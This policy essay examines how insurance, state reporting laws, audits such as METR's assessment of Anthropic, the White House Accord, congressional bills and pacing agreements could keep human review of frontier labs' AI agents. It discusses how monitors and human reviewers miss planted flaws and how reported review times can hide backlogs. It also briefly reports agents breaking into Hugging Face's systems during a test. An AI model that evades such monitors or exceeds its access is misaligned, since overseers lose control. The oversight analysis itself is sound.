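Other insurers sell cover to firms that pass an inspection. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits and tests agents against its own standard before insuring them. In the same year, Armilla began selling policies, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Policies like these could reward firms that measure how well they detect problems, but neither company has published evidence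 that its customers have fewer losses.

Cyber insurance shows how such conditions can fail. Many insurers require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had signed a statement that it used multi-factor authentication for staff and others with privileged access, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the company used it only for the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to be truthful, but it did not lead Travelers to find the gap before the attack. Insurers also compete, and one that requires planted-flaw tests may lose customers to one that sends a short questionnaire.

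### Small firms, outdated rules and relocation

Compliance costs are hardest on small firms, because much of the cost does not depend on size. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in 2009 that some American companies invested less or paid out more cash, apparently to stay below the size at which the Sarbanes-Oxley assessments applied. A three-person team would also struggle to find an independent reviewer for every change.

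Lawmakers have responded with exemptions and smaller penalties. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small firms face the lower of the two. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. The 2026 amendment extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies. Exempting small firms entirely would be a mistake, however, because a three-person shop can leak as many card numbers as a large one. It would be better to limit the duty to risky changes, whatever the size of the firm, and let small firms share the cost of detection tests.

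Laws can also keep requiring a check after a better one exists. A statute that required a human reviewer for every change would have seemed prudent in 2023, but could soon force firms to pay for a check that adds almost nothing. Vague wording such as "reasonable" adapts better to new technology, but the LabMD case shows that it can be hard to enforce. The payment card standard avoids part of the problem by accepting either human or automated review. A detection rule goes further by specifying the required result precisely and letting firms choose the method. The required detection rate and the test flaws would still need regular revision as agents changed.

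Strict rules might also drive firms away. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and new app releases fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel. But a firm that moves abroad is still bound by rules that depend on where it sells. The product liability directive makes importers liable for foreign products, and the market access rule applies to any broker that trades on American exchanges, wherever its programmers work. A firm can escape such rules only by leaving the market, which is more tempting when the market is small or the rules cover every product instead of only the dangerous ones.

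Business leaders and lawyers warned at a meeting in March 2026 that inconsistent national versions of the directive could fragment the EU's single market and increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. The meeting's organiser represents business interests, but firms can ask for a common standard either because they want weaker rules or because they want predictable ones.

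## Audits, reporting duties and pacing agreements for frontier labs

Product liability starts when a company puts a product on the market, and customers can only abandon products they use. An agent that a frontier lab keeps for its own research may never reach a customer, so neither pressure gives the lab much reason to keep its checks on that agent. Such an agent can still harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Negligence law covers some of this harm, but only after it happens.

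*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that labs would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else had them. Government testing, however, has mostly been timed to public release. In May 2026, the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (CGTN, 2026). A lab could comply with such an agreement and still run a model internally for months before anyone outside tested it.

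### State reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from a model that gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

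The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab that halved the number of transcripts its staff read would have to mention the change only if it affected the lab's own assessment of such a risk. The state can also penalise a lab for breaking its own framework, which gives labs a reason to promise little. For example, a promise of "appropriate human review" is much harder to break than a promise to read 500 transcripts a week. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

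New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs.

### What Apollo wants labs to report

Both states let labs choose their own measures, so outsiders cannot compare one lab's human review with another's. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common standard. Labs could then include the results in the reports state laws already require, or send them confidentially to the government.

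Their first measure is how many planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run similar tests on the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, but no lab has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

Pistillo and colleagues count a flaw as missed if neither the monitors nor the people identify it. Suppose a lab plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, software passes 40 of those to people, and the people recognise 30. On a literal reading, the lab missed 20 flaws, although people did not recognise 70 of the 100. Some of the other 50 flagged flaws may be harmless because software blocked the action, but a flag prevents harm only if software or a person acts on it. A standard should therefore require labs to report the result at each stage.

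The second measure is the time from an agent's action to the remedy, which consists of the wait for a flag, the wait for a person to review it, and the time that person takes to fix the problem. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in this time as an alarm. In their example, clearing a backlog of 5,000 flags at 50 reviews a week would take almost two years, and the average flag would wait nearly a year. If ordinary flags took up 40 of the 50 weekly reviews, clearing the backlog would take almost ten years.

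With enough reviewers for 500 flags a week, the lab would clear the backlog in ten weeks. But the alarm could fail even in the slow case if the lab reported times only for completed reviews. At the end of the first week, it would truthfully report 50 reviews, all done within a week, and leave out the 4,950 flags still waiting. Regulators would need to know the length of the queue too. Pistillo and colleagues also want labs to report separately the flags that agents resolve without a person, since a lab could otherwise shorten its reported times by handing reviews to agents.

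Their third proposal is a list of decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally or shutting agents down. Labs would report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions. To check whether people are really making them, labs would also plant bad proposals and count how many of the proposals people reject. Such decisions are rare, so the results would be imprecise. If executives rejected four of five planted proposals, their true rejection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%.

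Apollo could profit from such a standard, but its measures would still be more informative than the share of code that agents write, because they test whether the remaining human review works.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Labs write their own reports, so somebody outside has to check them. The most extensive check so far was METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, which also tested how much a lab will reveal voluntarily. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

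In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers can tell roughly how much they have to take on trust.

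The assessment still made public information that Anthropic had not released. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and an acknowledgment that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

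METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report. It found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey about how people used the model. An evaluator can therefore criticise a lab that invited it, and the lab may invite it back. But each lab can decline another review, which could make an evaluator more cautious even if nobody asks it to be.

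Labs seem to hide less when the subject is less useful to rivals. In an earlier exercise on the risk that agents inside a lab might act against its intentions, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it identifies. A competitor would gain little from evidence of an agent's misbehaviour but could use evidence of what speeds up research to catch up. Two exercises cannot prove that this explains the difference, but if it does, labs will disclose least in voluntary audits about the subjects where competition is strongest.

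METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues note that this dropped out of the assessment partway through. If competition shifts resources away from safety, that figure is one place the shift would appear. METR was also measuring the pace of research, so even an unredacted report would not have established how well people at Anthropic review their agents' work.

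In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for granting the access and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would remove Anthropic's control over what lawmakers see, and a committee could read the evidence in private. But a subpoena could make other labs less willing to invite evaluators, unless the law required them to.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

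Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising to hire their own auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

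The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

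The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording is broad enough to include agents used only inside the lab, which makes the Accord more relevant to internal use than the testing agreements are. But the announced commitments do not include a minimum amount of human review or a required detection rate. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not started.

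Labs have only partly kept earlier voluntary promises. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 20 companies had joined the 2024 Seoul summit commitment to publish safety policies by December 2025, and 12 had published them. The Accord's signatories are under more scrutiny, and the public can easily see whether they have hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the audit was any good.

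The reliability of an audit depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally hired the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. How well an AI lab reviews its agents' work is harder to measure than smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please a lab could do so even more easily.

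Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would designate private "independent verification organisations" with the expertise to assess AI models, and could withdraw the designation. The original bill gave developers that passed an assessment a legal defence against some injury claims. If labs can choose which organisation assesses them, however, the organisations will compete for clients, and the most lenient may attract the most. Assigning organisations to labs at random would prevent this, and repeating a sample of audits would reveal which organisations are lenient.

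### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would bind every large American lab. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Put forward by | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
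| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside labs and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law. Trahan's bill was introduced in July as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not taken up any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

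The proposals also differ in how much they would affect agents inside a lab. Approval before release, like the federal testing agreements, would leave internal use largely untouched. The SAFE AI Act's main advantage here is that evaluators working inside the lab could watch how people review agents every week, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. This is a change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

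### How a shared limit would work

Reporting and audits can expose a lab that cuts its checks, but a lab that keeps them may still fall behind. A limit on the pace of development would address this directly. Suppose two equal labs each need six months to develop a new model, plus two months if they review their agents' work properly. If only one lab reviews, it needs 24 months for three models and its rival needs 18, so it ends up six months behind. If a rule allows each lab one new model every eight months, the careful lab does not fall behind, and its rival gains no time by skipping review.

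The rule would weaken only competitive pressure, not the other three reasons human checks decline. A lab might also spend the two extra months on product features. A pacing rule would therefore work best alongside a required detection rate, which would give labs a reason to spend the extra time on review.

Anthropic's chief executive and many employees of frontier labs have called for a slower pace. Whether a limit held would depend largely on how well inspectors could verify compliance. In the two-firm game, a firm that cut its checks while its rival kept them gained 3. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine above 6 would remove the incentive to cut checks. If they caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed 30, or three times the firm's normal profit. Inspectors can monitor large data centres through their electricity use and chip purchases, so a limit on computing power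 for training is easier to enforce than a limit on the share of research done by agents. But a lab could still advance by using its permitted computing power more efficiently, and without seeing confidential data, inspectors would have trouble telling a training run from ordinary use of a model.

A private agreement between labs could also break competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. A pacing agreement is meant to protect the public, unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, but both involve rivals agreeing to develop a technology more slowly.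 Agreeing on common audit standards is less risky, because each lab can still develop as fast as it likes.

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself or by authorising the agreement. In 2020, the government used the Defense Production Act to protect medical suppliers from antitrust claims when they coordinated during the pandemic. Official supervision would also make it harder for the leading labs to use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors.

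Foreign labs are a harder problem. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead of the best foreign lab, both advance at the same speed, and a limit then halves the American pace. The foreign lab would catch up in 16 months, or later if it depends on copying American work, since there would be less to copy. A temporary limit might therefore do little harm, while a permanent one would need foreign governments to join. Those governments would also want to verify American compliance, which would mean letting a rival's inspectors near some of the most valuable computers in the country.

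Domestic firms can also stay outside the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models, but neither is among its six signatories. If the signatories slowed down, customers and researchers could move to companies that had not signed. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Governments could require AI companies to accept the limit before getting access to advanced chips or large data centres, provided that few suppliers control those chips or data centres.

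### The case against

Labs object that useful reports reveal secrets. A report on how much computing power agents may use without permission also reveals something about how the lab does research, and a leak would help the lab's rivals. SB 53 lets labs redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction in general terms and keep the full version for five years. According to a summary on PulseAugur, METR has proposed sharing sensitive information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also acknowledges that disclosure, like liability, can discourage labs from looking for risks. A compulsory test with planted flaws would largely prevent this.

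Secrecy is a weaker objection to reporting the measures that matter most for oversight. For example, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch. A lab may find that number embarrassing, but it would struggle to justify withholding it from a regulator.

Audits can also become routine. An auditor who visits once a year may describe a system that the lab has already replaced, and staff can prepare for a visit they expect. More frequent audits would not require many people. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work, so repeating it every quarter at six labs would take roughly 14 full-time employees. But people who understand the research and do not depend on the labs for their next job are scarce. Even they might stop looking closely if every visit were the same, so they would have to keep changing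 what they test.

The most serious objection to pacing is that it would slow safety research too. Agents already do some of this work, as in Anthropic's project on weak models supervising stronger ones. Better models may also make better monitors. But a monitor only has to keep up with the agents it watches, which would also improve more slowly under the limit. A limit on training new models would let labs continue safety research with the models they have and give human reviewers more time to study them. Lawmakers could exempt safety research altogether, but labs would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety research.
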